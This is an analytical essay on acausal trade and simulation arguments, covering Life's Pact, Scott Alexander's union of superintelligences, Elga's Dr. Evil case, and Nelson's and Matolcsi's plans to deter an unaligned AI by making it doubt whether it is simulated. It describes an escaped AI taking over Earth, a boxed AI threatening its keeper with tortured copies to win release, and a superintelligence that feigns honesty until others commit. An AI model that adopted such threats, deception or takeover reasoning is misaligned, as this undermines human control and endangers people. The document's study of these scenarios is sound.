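The speed prior takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Doubling the time needed to compute something roughly halves its probability. Schmidhuber proposed this prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, arguing that whoever computes universes probably has limited resources. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adopts it because it is easier to compute than the Solomonoff prior.

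The speed prior gives less weight to simulations run in large, slow hosts. A computation must run through the host's history up to the start of the simulation before it reaches the simulated copy of our world. If this takes a thousand times as long as computing our world directly, the simulated copy has roughly a thousandth of the weight (own illustration).

Very long afterlives also become less attractive. According to Schmidhuber, the probability that our universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the same limit applied to a steward's heaven, its probability of lasting a thousand times longer than the world before it would be at most about one in a thousand, so promising more time would add little to the expected reward. But he makes an exception for universes whose early stages are much harder to compute than their later ones, and a heaven that doesn't need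 accurate physics could qualify.

### Two attempts at a formula

A commenter who favoured the speed prior proposed that the pact is worth entering only if

X > Y / Z

X is the share of its computing power that a host uses for the pact. Y is the computing power needed to simulate people in heaven, as a fraction of that needed to simulate them under ordinary physics. Z is the measure that the host's search gives to the worlds it simulates, as a fraction of the measure those worlds have without any host.

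X/Y is therefore the amount of heavenly life the host can provide. It has to exceed 1/Z because the commenter wanted heavenly life to outweigh ordinary life, including the ordinary lives of the same people in unsimulated universes. If Y is 0.01 and Z is 0.5, the host must use more than 2 per cent of its computing power. If Z is 0.005, the host would need more than twice the computing power it has (own calculation). The pact fails whenever Z is smaller than Y, since X can't exceed 1.

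Yass found the formula impossible to follow, partly because the commenter later approximated Y as the host's spending on heavens divided by its spending on physical simulations. On that definition, the condition becomes harder to meet as the host spends more on heavens, because the extra spending raises Y faster than X. The formula makes sense only if Y is a price. It is also stricter than necessary for a self-interested adherent, who only has to expect a reward worth more than her sacrifice.

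Yass offered a different condition:

Rah > Rasp × (Rap + Rah)

All three symbols stand for shares of the host's computing power. The host spends Rap on physical simulations and Rah on heavens. Rasp is the share that simulated people can use inside their world, which is much smaller than Rap because simulating the physics takes most of the computing power. Yass assumed that people value a world roughly by the computing power available to them in it. The left side is then what the simulated people receive, and the right side is what they give up if they devote the same shares of their own computing power to the pact.

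This condition is very easy to meet. If Rap is 1 per cent and Rasp is one millionth, the host only has to devote a little over one hundred-millionth of its computing power to heavens (own calculation). But the condition covers only civilisations that have a steward. Unsimulated civilisations make the same sacrifice and receive nothing, and Yass argues, based on measure, that they are far more common.

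### A model with levels

The following model, which is this report's own, counts both groups. Universes fall into levels, and civilisations at level k + 1 can simulate those at level k. Let m(k) be the measure of the unsimulated universes at level k, and C(k) the computing power of each. Every civilisation gives a share s of its computing power to the pact. A fraction e of that share reaches simulated adherents as reward, and the rest goes to simulating physics and worlds where nobody adheres.

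Weighted by measure, unsimulated civilisations at level k pay s × m(k) × C(k). Their simulated counterparts receive e × s × m(k+1) × C(k+1) from the level above. A civilisation that can't tell which group it is in has to consider both amounts. The share s cancels out, so level k gains only if

e × m(k+1) × C(k+1) > m(k) × C(k)

The model leaves out the much smaller amounts of computing power that simulated civilisations contribute, since their hosts have already supplied it. The table shows how much computing power a host needs if e is 0.1 and each extra bit in its laws halves its measure.

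| Extra bits in the host's laws | Host's measure compared with the simulant's | Computing power the host needs, compared with the simulant's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | more than 10 times |
| 10 | about a thousandth | more than 10,000 times |
| 20 | about a millionth | more than 10 million times |
| 40 | about a trillionth | more than 10 trillion times |

These figures are large but not obviously impossible. A few bits can describe an enormous number, so a slightly longer program might produce a universe with far more room for computers. If a host whose program was 20 bits longer had a hundred million times our computing power, level k would receive about 9.5 units for each unit it spent. If the host had only a million times our computing power, level k would receive about 0.1 (own calculation).

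The first row is relevant to an exchange in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*. One participant objects that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can simulate only a sample, which tempts civilisations to enjoy the benefits of trade without rewarding others. Another replies that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should also be simulated a million times, and that simulators can reward only those they see rewarding others. This addresses cheating, but among civilisations with equal measure and computing power, each still receives back only the fraction e of what it gives.

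The same participant suggests that a host could insert its own universe into the simulations its simulants run, so that they would reward it. But the simulants' computing power would come from the host, which would get back only part of what it had supplied.

### What the levels pay and receive in total

Now suppose there are three levels and no civilisation above them. Each gives 1 per cent, e is again 0.1, and measure multiplied by computing power rises twentyfold at each step (own illustration).

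| Level | Measure × computing power | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | 400 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 421 | 4.21 | 0.42 |

Levels 1 and 2 receive twice what they give, while level 3 loses everything it gives. The total received is e times the amount given by all levels above the lowest. Even if nothing were wasted (e = 1), the total received would be less than the total given by exactly the lowest level's contribution, which rewards nobody.

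If there were no highest level, every level could gain, as in a pyramid scheme that never ran out of recruits. Yass's original post relied partly on this, assuming that the complexity of universes with life has no upper limit, or that the number of civilisations doesn't fall off sharply as complexity rises, or that nobody can work out where the limit is. Failing that, civilisations with similar physics might simulate one another well enough, but in the model they lose by the exchange. If e is 0.1, every level of an endless hierarchy gains only if measure multiplied by computing power rises more than tenfold at each step. The totals are then infinite, so comparing them no longer shows whether the pact gains anything overall.

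If there is a highest level, the pact can produce an overall gain only if the same resources are worth more to some civilisations than to others. Suppose the value of computing power rises with its logarithm, so that doubling it is worth the same to a rich civilisation as to a poor one. Level 3 then loses little by giving up 1 per cent of its computing power. If level 1 has most of the measure, an agent choosing a policy before it knew its level would care mainly about the policy's effects on level 1.

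However, only simulated civilisations receive the reward, and diminishing returns also reduce the value of a very large reward. In the table, level 1 receives 0.02 for every unit of computing power that its unsimulated civilisations own. If the simulated civilisations at level 1 have a tenth as much measure as the unsimulated ones, each receives a fifth of what it already had, and the average gain exceeds the loss from giving 1 per cent. If they have only a thousandth as much measure, each receives twenty times what it had, but the average gain is smaller than that loss (own calculation). So a steward would do better to give modest rewards to many civilisations than very large rewards to a few.

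Universes might also differ in what they can produce easily. One commenter imagined a universe with plenty of time but little room to store information. Its inhabitants could easily study short-lived universes that held more information, and the inhabitants of those universes might be able to do something for them in return. A reward could then be worth more to the recipient than what the giver gave up to provide it. But the commenter thought this would work only if stewards relied on proofs instead of full simulations. On the ordinary view of identity, relying on proofs would leave nobody to reward.

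### How the pact could unravel from the top

Level 3 has a selfish reason to contribute only while it doesn't know that it is level 3. The commenter who proposed the first formula pointed out that if civilisations discovered the true measure and could compute it, they could find their place in the ranking. The highest civilisation would know that nobody could reward it, so it would refuse to join. The civilisation below would know that its only possible host had refused, so it would refuse too, and so on down the ranking. Cooperation in a joint simulation fails for the same reason when the players know the maximum number of simulations.

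Yass added that the chain could break in the middle. If the civilisations at one level can show that the level above has too little measure, they have no reason to adhere, and everyone below them loses their hosts. Uncertainty about the measure gives some protection. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, for example, though the speed prior would make it easier for a civilisation to work out its position.

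Yass's fix requires civilisations to commit to the pact before they learn their level. A host can enforce this by rewarding only simulants who committed in time. The highest civilisation has no host, so it would keep the commitment only if it were updateless. Yass thought an updateless agent would be bound even without an explicit promise. This matters because a civilisation might understand its own physics long before it thinks of the pact.

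But an updateless agent keeps only policies that were worth adopting in advance. In the three-level example, civilisations at all levels together spend 4.21 units of computing power and receive 0.42. An agent that valued a unit equally at every level would therefore decline to commit, even before it knew which level it was at. Committing early can stop the pact from unravelling, but only if computing power is worth enough more at some levels than at others to make the pact worthwhile.

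### How it could unravel from the bottom

Yass also found an argument that starts with the simplest worlds, where civilisations live under laws too simple for them to simulate anyone who could adhere to the pact. These civilisations can't do what the pact requires, so stewards have no reason to simulate them. Civilisations one level up then have no possible adherents to reward, so they can't qualify either. The same reasoning applies to every level above that.

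The pact's recursive definition is a problem because nobody can become an adherent by rewarding adherents unless somebody qualifies in another way. In response, Yass added a rule that the simplest civilisations belong to the pact and that stewards must simulate them. Yass thought this no more arbitrary than proposing the pact.

The rule gives the definition a starting point, and hosts higher up can enforce it. But it also adds another detail that civilisations must agree on without communicating.

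### The cost of simulations inside simulations

When simulants run their own simulations, they use their host's computing power. A commenter also objected that each new level divides the host's resources further, so a simulated civilisation that runs simulations demands more and more computing power from its simulators.

If each civilisation gives 1 per cent of its available computing power to simulations, a host's direct simulations get 1 per cent, the simulations inside those get at most 0.01 per cent, and the next layer gets at most 0.0001 per cent. If the host keeps to its own budget, these shares add up to less than 1.02 per cent (own calculation), so the layers can't use up the host's computing power. However, the inner worlds may have too little computing power to contain anyone.

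Yass replied that a civilisation forbidden to run simulations would still use its resources as it spread, evolved and competed. Simulating all this might take more effort than simulating large numbers of similar computers, which a host could run on specialised hardware. The commenter answered that a computer is the hardest thing to simulate, because a host has to reproduce its every operation, whereas it can model a distant galaxy as a single point and a cloud of gas with a few equations.

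Yass and the commenter were comparing different alternatives. Yass's comparison is relevant to whether stewards should demand nested simulations from civilisations that will use huge amounts of energy anyway, and the commenter's to whether a host should let a world reach that stage at all. Yass later agreed that the commenter's assumption, that simulators would mostly run approximations of their own physics, was probably more realistic than the pact's assumption of ever simpler laws.

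A theoretical argument by Schmidhuber also suggests that nested simulations needn't require a prohibitive amount of computation. He considers an observer who builds a machine to simulate all computable universes, including universes where others do the same. If successive states of the observer's universe don't become disproportionately hard to compute, the observer's simulations can run as fast as the original, apart from a constant factor. That factor could still be decisive for a steward. If it made each simulation require a thousand times as much computation, far less of the steward's contribution would be left for rewards.

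Yass suggested several ways to save resources. A steward could move its simulants to heaven before their civilisation grew too large, provided it already knew whether they adhered. It could fake the innermost worlds by giving simulated simulators false reports of a simulation and false memories of checking it. Or it could reward simulants just for committing to the pact, so that only top-level civilisations had to carry it out. Each of these would raise e, but e can't exceed 1 in the model, so none of them can make the total received exceed the total spent.

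One commenter doubted that a top-level universe would have limited computing power, arguing that a novelist can write that a character wrote a novel containing an endless series of authors as easily as any other sentence. The reply was that the sentence doesn't carry out any computation. If some universes did have unlimited computing power, they could also hold far more observers than limited ones, so we should be surprised to find limits in ours. Those limits are weaker evidence against unlimited universes if we are simulated, because a host without limits could simulate a world that has them.

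### The version that relies on quantum immortality

Yass distinguished the ordinary pact, nicknamed "drypat", from a version that assumes quantum immortality. In that version, stewards can be rare, as long as they continue an adherent's experience more often than other causes do.

This means that the rewards in the model only have to outweigh the alternatives. They no longer have to make up for the sacrifices of every unsimulated adherent, because those adherents expect to continue in a steward's heaven. Yass asked whether someone whose computation stopped on all but one of a thousand computers wouldn't care a great deal about what happened on the last one.

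The commenter who favoured the speed prior doubted that people needed a higher universe's help to outweigh bad continuations. A civilisation could presumably provide better ones within its own universe, for instance by recording minds and running them after death, so people who believed in quantum immortality wouldn't need the pact. Assuming quantum immortality also doesn't help people at the highest level, since no higher universe exists to simulate copies of them.

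Madsen, who had always relied on this view of identity, was mostly unmoved when Yass told him about the argument from measure. When Yass later gave up this version too, the sacrifices of unsimulated adherents had to be included in the calculation again.

In 2020, Yass added a note saying that the pact's accounting didn't seem to work, because civilisations can't get more measure than they spend by "trading up". The model gives the same result for all civilisations together whenever there is a highest level. Some civilisations can still gain, as those at levels 1 and 2 did in the example when they got back twice what they contributed, but only because level 3 gave up 4 units and received nothing.

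## Scott Alexander's union of superintelligences

Stewards in Life's Pact give to worlds that can give them nothing back, so the highest level always loses in the model above. In *The Hour I First Believed*, posted on Slate Star Codex on 1 April 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander described a pact whose members serve one another instead. They are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, and each controls a universe that the others cannot affect. Alexander joked that atheists may speculate about God only on April Fools' Day, because they can then say they were kidding, but he defended parts of the argument seriously in the comments.

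The argument runs as follows:

1. Every universe that a consistent piece of mathematics could describe exists, and simpler universes exist to a greater degree.
2. In each universe, life arises and eventually builds a superintelligence, which takes control of that universe.
3. No superintelligence can affect another universe, but each can simulate the simplest universes and learn which superintelligences they contain.
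4. Superintelligences that simulate each other can make deals without communicating.
5. The most efficient deal is to adopt a common set of values, so they all do.
6. Strong members give extra weight to the values of weak ones, because they might have been weak themselves.
7. The members therefore maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which utilitarians regard as the moral law.
8. They also care about mortals, and can reward those who keep the moral law by simulating them and continuing their lives after death.

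Alexander concludes that the members amount to a single entity that spans all universes, watches how people behave and may reward the good.

### Deals between universes

The argument uses the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse, in which each universe is a mathematical object consisting of starting conditions and rules for how they develop. A superintelligence can therefore find out what is in other universes by listing the simplest sets of rules and working through them in turn, without receiving a signal from any of those universes.

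One commenter objected that negotiation is pointless if everything happens somewhere, since some partners will cooperate and others will defect whatever anyone decides. The extra weight on simple universes partly answers this, because a superintelligence can still care how much of the total measure contains cooperation. Similarly, a gambler cares about the odds even if every outcome occurs in some universe.

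Alexander explains the deals with a prisoner's dilemma between two people in separate rooms who each have a perfect simulation of the other's brain. You think of an offer, and your opponent learns of it by simulating you. You then simulate your opponent to see whether they would accept and keep to it. If so, you both cooperate, and neither of you has to trust the other because each has already seen what the other will do.

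Perfect simulations of this kind can't exist for every pair of players. A commenter, Peter Gerdes, imagined one player who always does the opposite of what the simulation predicts the other will do, and another who always copies the move predicted for the first. If the first cooperates, the second must defect, but the second defects only if the first does, so no pair of predictions can be correct. Players who want a deal can avoid such strategies, as Oesterheld's program does by sometimes cooperating outright, but a player who wants to be unpredictable may succeed.

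The two-room example is also easier than the case it represents. In *“Fully” acausal trade* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that players in neighbouring rooms will interact after they decide, whereas players in separate universes never will. He has a simple method for breaking acausal trade that works between universes but not between rooms.

### Value handshakes

Superintelligences could make many separate trades. In one of Alexander's examples, an AI that wants to protect sentient beings turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. In another universe, an AI that wants paperclips spares a young civilisation in return. He thinks merging their values would be more efficient, and he calls this a values handshake.

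Alexander's example takes place in a single universe. Humans build an AI to fill the universe with paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one to fill it with thumbtacks, and the two meet. If they fought, the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Instead of fighting, both rewrite themselves as a new AI whose goal is a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. They avoid a war and can use each resource for whatever it suits best.

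Suppose there are 100 units of iron and 100 of brass. A unit of iron makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit of brass makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the AIs divide each metal 60–40 and don't trade, they end up with 180 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. A merged AI can make 200 of each by using all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks (own illustration).

However, an AI with a 60–40 mix of values would not necessarily make a 60–40 mix of products. If every unit of metal made one paperclip or one thumbtack, an AI that valued a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4 would make only paperclips, so the thumbtack AI would want a different formula. Superintelligences in separate universes would have to settle on a formula without talking, and they couldn't base the weights on who would win a war, because they can't fight.

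A member of Alexander's union no longer wants to cheat once it has changed its values, whereas a steward in Life's Pact keeps its own values and behaves well because a host may be checking. One commenter suggested that a clever superintelligence could act like an honest member until the others had committed themselves, then break the deal. Another replied that the others' simulations would reveal the plan.

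A third commenter cited the economist Bengt Holmström's theorem that no scheme for sharing a team's output can be balanced, stable and fully efficient at once. The theorem assumes that nobody can observe how much each member contributes, so it doesn't apply if simulations reveal everything. It could apply if a weak member can't simulate a stronger one accurately.

### Why the strong would provide for the weak

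If members weighted values by power, the union would mostly serve the strong. Alexander expects something fairer because of a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In it, God tells you that he decided yesterday to toss a coin. If it came up heads, he would ask you for $5. If it came up tails, he would give you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid the $5 on heads. His predictions are always right, and the coin has come up heads. The puzzle is whether you should pay.

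Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But you already know that the coin came up heads, so paying now just costs you $5. Causal and evidential reasoners both refuse. An updateless agent pays, for the same reason that it abstains after a bad roll in Hofstadter's telegram game. Alexander thinks most people would refuse, but that anyone designing an AI would want it to pay.

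A commenter replied that another being might punish people for their willingness to pay. If such beings are as likely as generous ones, and their fines are as large as the prizes, being willing to pay gains you nothing on average. You have reason to pay only if you think the generous kind is more common, or if the puzzle rules out the punishing kind.

Alexander extends the idea to a rich person and a poor one. The poor person claims to have resolved, before God decided which of them would be rich, to be generous if rich, provided the other would have done the same. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for society without knowing their own place in it. Powerful superintelligences that reason this way would give more weight to the values of weak ones.

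This looks easier in the puzzle than it is, because the prize there is 200,000 times the payment. Suppose one of two superintelligences will get 90 units of resources and the other 10, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Each expects 50 units on average whether or not they agree to share equally. A superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible therefore gains nothing from the agreement. But if the value of resources rises with their square root, sharing increases its expected value from about 6.3 to 7.1, and it should agree (own illustration).

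It is also unclear what the members should imagine not knowing. According to a commentary on the post at Issawiki, some superintelligences may never have had a chance of being strong, for instance because they value leaving resources unused. The commentary adds that Dai and Karnofsky have used veil-of-ignorance reasoning to reach competing conclusions. Dai concludes that one might care less about the vast resources going unused in space, while Karnofsky gives more weight to views that focus on the long term.

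Timing is a further difficulty, because insurance must be agreed before the outcome is known. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, describes one such arrangement as "selling non-existence insurance too late". Elsewhere in the series, he imagines disembodied representatives, one for each set of values, bargaining before the universe begins. No real superintelligence was ever in that position, so only an updateless one would keep to the terms.

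The same problem can arise on Earth. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody agrees to share power before AI transforms the world. Once one major power pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate, and the losers get nothing.

### What mortals could expect

Alexander gives several reasons why the union would care about species that have not yet built a superintelligence. Altruistic species will have built some of the union's members and passed on their values to them. A species might also build a future member, and that member could make kindness to its creators a condition of joining. Finally, mortals might be provisional members. They would do what the union wanted in universes it couldn't reach, and it would help them in its own.

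To help them, the union would use simulation capture, Alexander's name for an idea of Armstrong's. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that the idea probably goes back to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In Armstrong's version, an AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it has made a million conscious copies of her, all hearing the same message, and will torture them unless she lets it out. If she believes it, she should think she is a million times more likely to be a copy than the original.

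The keeper has good reason not to believe the AI's claim that it has made copies of her. She can't see whether the copies exist, so a lie would serve the AI just as well. Christiano added that it is better to be someone who responds to promises but doesn't give in to threats. The union makes promises, so mortals have more reason to respond to it. But they can't see the union either, and it would need to be altruistic or updateless to reward them afterwards.

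Suppose the union runs a thousand simulations of a woman's life and moves the simulated versions to a better world when she dies. If all the versions count equally, she has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of waking up there. Alexander also suggests a stronger view, in which identical copies share one consciousness. On this view, most of her goes with the simulated copies when their experiences begin to differ from the original's.

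This view makes the odds harder to justify. One commenter pointed out that if identical copies are a single consciousness, a million of them should count no more than one. Another imagined slicing a computer like a loaf of bread, with every slice still running the whole program. This would multiply the copies without changing anything the simulated person felt.

Weighting copies by measure avoids this difficulty but brings back the problem with Life's Pact. If the universe that runs the thousand simulations has a millionth of the measure of the woman's own universe, her chance of waking up in the better world is about 0.1 per cent (own calculation).

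Alexander thought that capturing a person would be simplest at the moment of death. But Issawiki points out that the union would have to simulate her whole life to find out what state she was in when she died. A benevolent union would therefore have to repeat her suffering first, as the builders of simulated heavens would.

A provisional member only has to be good, because the union's values are supposed to be the moral law. She doesn't have to simulate anyone, as an adherent of Life's Pact does. But it is doubtful that the union's values are the moral law. Issawiki suggests that most civilisations may fail to give their AIs the values they intended, in which case the union will average those mistakes and its law will look alien to us. If the union instead counted every individual, it would favour whichever species bred fastest. Even a perfect average of everyone's goals might not serve everyone's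 welfare, since some beings might want to hurt themselves.

Mortals have no way of finding out what the union wants. When a reader suggested that its mixed values might explain some odd religious rules, Alexander replied that he couldn't think of a way for it to tell our universe what it wanted. Any correct guess about its values would be a coincidence. A reward can't motivate people to do what the union wants if they don't know what that is.

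### Whether the simulations could work

In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that trade by simulation fails whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. A perfect simulation, he says, would have all the qualities of a real universe, and Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate. Heinen concludes that a superintelligence couldn't observe its own perfect simulation, and so couldn't use it to trade.

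The conclusion doesn't follow. Alexander's universes can't communicate because no causal connection exists between them, whereas a simulation runs on its host's computer. The host can learn about a distant universe by reading its own computer's memory, just as you can read a letter in your hand while an identical copy is locked in a vault. Heinen's point that a simulation and the universe it simulates look alike supports Alexander's argument, because simulation capture requires mortals not to know which version they are.

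Heinen also notes that a host would change course in response to what it saw, and its partner would have to predict that change too. One commenter pointed out that two universes that fully simulated each other would face the same endless regress as two programs that do so, which would require more than finite computing power.

So the simulations have to leave something out. Heinen argues that a small error in an imperfect simulation would grow until the simulation no longer matched the original, and that the host couldn't detect the mismatch. An error of one part in a trillion that doubled every day would be as large as the quantity itself after forty days (own calculation). Heinen adds that a simple superintelligence would take too long to simulate a complex one, so the members would need to agree on a limit to their complexity. They could agree on it only through acausal trade, which the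 limit was supposed to make possible.

The time lag matters less than he suggests, because separate universes have no common clock. A slow simulation is still useful if it finishes before the host has to act. Errors in the simulation are more serious, since they could change which superintelligence a universe produces, or whether it produces one.

But trade doesn't require a perfect match. In the earlier example of Bill and Rose's caps, a player who valued the other's cap at 100 times their own needed only a little over one per cent dependence between the two choices. Heinen's objection refutes Alexander's claim that members need no trust, but it doesn't rule out every deal between members who are uncertain about each other.

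The argument about perfect simulations doesn't apply if superintelligences reason about each other without running full simulations, for instance by proving how a partner would decide. They also don't need a limit on complexity, because a complex agent may follow a simple rule for making deals. The worry about errors remains, because they would still be uncertain who their partners are. A contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that most writing on the subject hides this problem by describing two agents who can model each other. Real partners would have no description of each other, and there are more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe.

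As in Life's Pact, however, reasoning can't replace simulating those who are to be rewarded. An error of the size Heinen describes could produce a different person or no person at all. His objection therefore weakens the case for the afterlife more than the case for the deals.

Heinen's last objection is that Tegmark's view treats consciousness as mathematics when nobody understands consciousness. That is a fair reason to doubt the first step, but the deals could still happen in some other kind of multiverse, as long as its members could work out what it contained.

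### Universes without a single ruler

Alexander assumes that each civilisation ends up under one superintelligence. Issawiki objects that AI might develop gradually, as Christiano expects, so that several AIs compete and none has complete control. Forethought describes a future where rival powers agree in advance to share resources, then use AI to enforce the agreement. This would also leave more than one party in charge.

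Value handshakes could still unite the AIs within a universe, as they did with the paperclip and thumbtack makers. Failing that, each AI could join the wider union with whatever it controlled. But an AI that devoted much of its resources to calculations about other universes could fall behind its rivals. A commenter described a similar case, in which an AI works out the perfect division of the galaxy but then finds that its rival has already turned half of it into thumbtacks.

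Some superintelligences might never want to join the union. According to Issawiki, an AI that starts out with causal decision theory won't rewrite itself to use an updateless theory. It may change how it deals with agents that can respond to the change, but it sees no benefit in cooperating with agents it can't affect. Nothing the union's members did would alter its behaviour, so they would have no reason to include its values, and its universe would remain outside the union.

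### Rival pacts

Agents that want to join a pact might still form several. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to live as a believer. A standard objection is that there are many possible gods, and one may punish people for worshipping another. Any pact that rewards its adherents, including Life's Pact, faces the same objection.

In the earlier example of Life's Pact, an adherent paid 1 for a 5 per cent chance of a reward of 1,000, and so expected to gain 49. Now suppose that hosts are divided equally among n pacts with incompatible demands, and each rewards only its own adherents. The expected gain from following one of them is

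50/n − 1

An adherent's expected gain is 4 with ten pacts, zero with fifty, and −0.5 with a hundred (own calculation). It is lower if some pacts punish the adherents of others, and higher if a single way of life satisfies several pacts.

A comment on Alexander's post describes a rival union. An alien species that eats its babies builds a superintelligence that also values baby-eating. Because some of its designers doubted that other universes existed, the superintelligence cares more about its own universe than others. Joining Alexander's union would mean less baby-eating in its own universe in exchange for slightly more elsewhere, so it refuses. It merges only with superintelligences that can tolerate its habits and want things it is happy to provide. Mortals who live by this union's values wake after death to an eternity of eating babies and being eaten.

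Armstrong also commented that there might be several trade networks and that we would belong to only one. In another post in his *Acausal trade* series, he considers agents whose values directly conflict, such as one that wants more green things and one that wants fewer. Each agent would rather its partner did nothing than work for a mixture that included the opposing goal. They might still agree not to pursue these goals, but they have little reason to merge.

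The usual answer is that good reasoners would converge on one pact. Alexander thinks joining his union is always better for a superintelligence, even a selfish one, so all sane superintelligences would join. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argues that cooperation between agents who reason alike leads to one best compromise between moral views, and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. They leave open whether there is also one best set of norms for acausal dealings.

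Large unions have an advantage. Suppose each member gives up 0.5 units of value to do every other member a favour worth 1 unit to the recipient. A member of a union of ten gains 4.5 units, while a member of a union of five gains only 2 (own illustration). Armstrong describes another effect, which he calls double decrease. When a network has fewer contributors, each gets less from it and so contributes less, which effectively shrinks the network further. He suggests that this effect, or threats between networks, might make it almost always better to belong to just one.

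That gives agents a reason to want a large union, but not a way to choose which one to join. They could weight values by power, count every superintelligence equally or count every individual, and each rule would favour different members. Armstrong expects agents to disagree about fairness too. Those who accept the widest range of deals would belong to the largest networks but gain less from each partner. Agents using the same rule would still calculate different averages if they had different beliefs about which other agents exist.

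The baby-eaters' refusal contradicts the claim that joining is always better. A superintelligence gains from a merger only if what others do for its values outweighs what it gives up, which may not be the case for one that cares mainly about its own universe. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for superintelligences that have compatible values and similar beliefs and care about what happens in other universes. Mortals would still have to guess which union, if any, was watching them, and they know even less than its members about what it demands.

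## Promising a powerful agent a reward in case it is simulated

In Alexander's union, strong agents simulate weak ones. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined the reverse in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), which Christiano thought was probably the origin of simulation capture. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battle station on the moon that nobody can attack. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defence Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has made an exact duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the station, where the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he does what Dr. Evil would do to surrender, and will torture him if he doesn't.

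The Force can't harm the original Dr. Evil on the moon, but Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga's indifference principle holds that if two people in the same world have indistinguishable experiences, each should consider himself equally likely to be either one. Dr. Evil should therefore be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate. Elga concludes that he should surrender, since he would rather give up his plan than face an even chance of torture.

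Elga defends the principle with another story. Scientists duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Suppose they wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should give heads a probability of 10 per cent. Now suppose they wake both men whatever the coin does, and one of them learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. He knows just what the lone waker knew, so he should again give heads 10 per cent. If a was his credence in being Al before he learned this, and the coin has no bearing on who he is, then

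0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

which is true only if a is one half. Halfers and thirders can both accept this, because there are two men whichever way the coin lands.

However, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by keeping hundreds of brains in vats, each of which had his experiences and would be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a race. Rolf Nelson, whose blog includes *Things that could go wrong* (2007), noted that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion, and guessed that the threat would not actually deter him.

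### From deterrence to reward

In 2007, Nelson proposed using the same kind of doubt against a hostile AI. He imagined one future in which people build a friendly AI in 2040, and another in which a rogue AI escapes that year. The rogue AI's only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do so, which would kill everyone. People in the first future could have their friendly AI simulate such rogue AIs and give them the number only if they spared humanity. A rogue AI in the second future couldn't rule out being one of these simulations. Nelson gave the plan a low chance of success and called it a possible "last line of defense".

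One critic replied that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would then find threats pointless. Someone else answered that this would fail against simulators who carried out their threats regardless. Other participants recast the plan as a bargain between the friendly AI and the rogue one, which gives the rogue AI less reason to make itself unable to understand the offer.

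*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version of that bargain. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of its makers. People cannot run simulations once such an AI has taken over their world, so the plan relies on civilisations that kept control of their own worlds. Once these civilisations are rich, they simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If an unaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, they watch what it does.

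To earn a reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is simulated. If it complies, its hosts reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe. If it doesn't, it gets at most a server to run on. Matolcsi would deduct from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but would still give the AI two if it permanently left some humans alive and free.

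The timing rule serves the same purpose as early commitment in Life's Pact. An unsimulated AI will probably eventually realize that nobody can reward it, but by then it can no longer harm the humans.

These simulations would contain people. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors, or figures that behave like people but feel nothing. If the AI would notice the difference, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. If real AIs would have feelings, he can't avoid simulating AIs that have them too. If hosts simulated only unfeeling AIs, an AI that felt anything would know it was real.

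### When sparing humanity pays

Let q be the AI's credence that it is simulated, R the value of the reward, and c what it gives up by sparing humanity if it is not simulated. Sparing humanity pays if

q × R > (1 − q) × c

Suppose that if the AI spares the humans, it gets a reward of ten planets if it is simulated and loses one planet if it is not. If it thinks the probability q that it is simulated is 20 per cent, it expects to gain two planets and lose 0.8, so it should spare them. With this reward and loss, it should do so whenever q is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent (own illustration). As in Life's Pact, a causal reasoner can accept this.

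The hosts have to make a small request, because if they asked for half the universe, they would have to offer a comparable amount in return, and they might have many AIs to reward. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued in an earlier post that no simulation scheme, however clever, could make an AI hand over half the universe to people who would give its simulated copies less than that. Matolcsi agreed and said this was why he asked for one planet and offered more in return.

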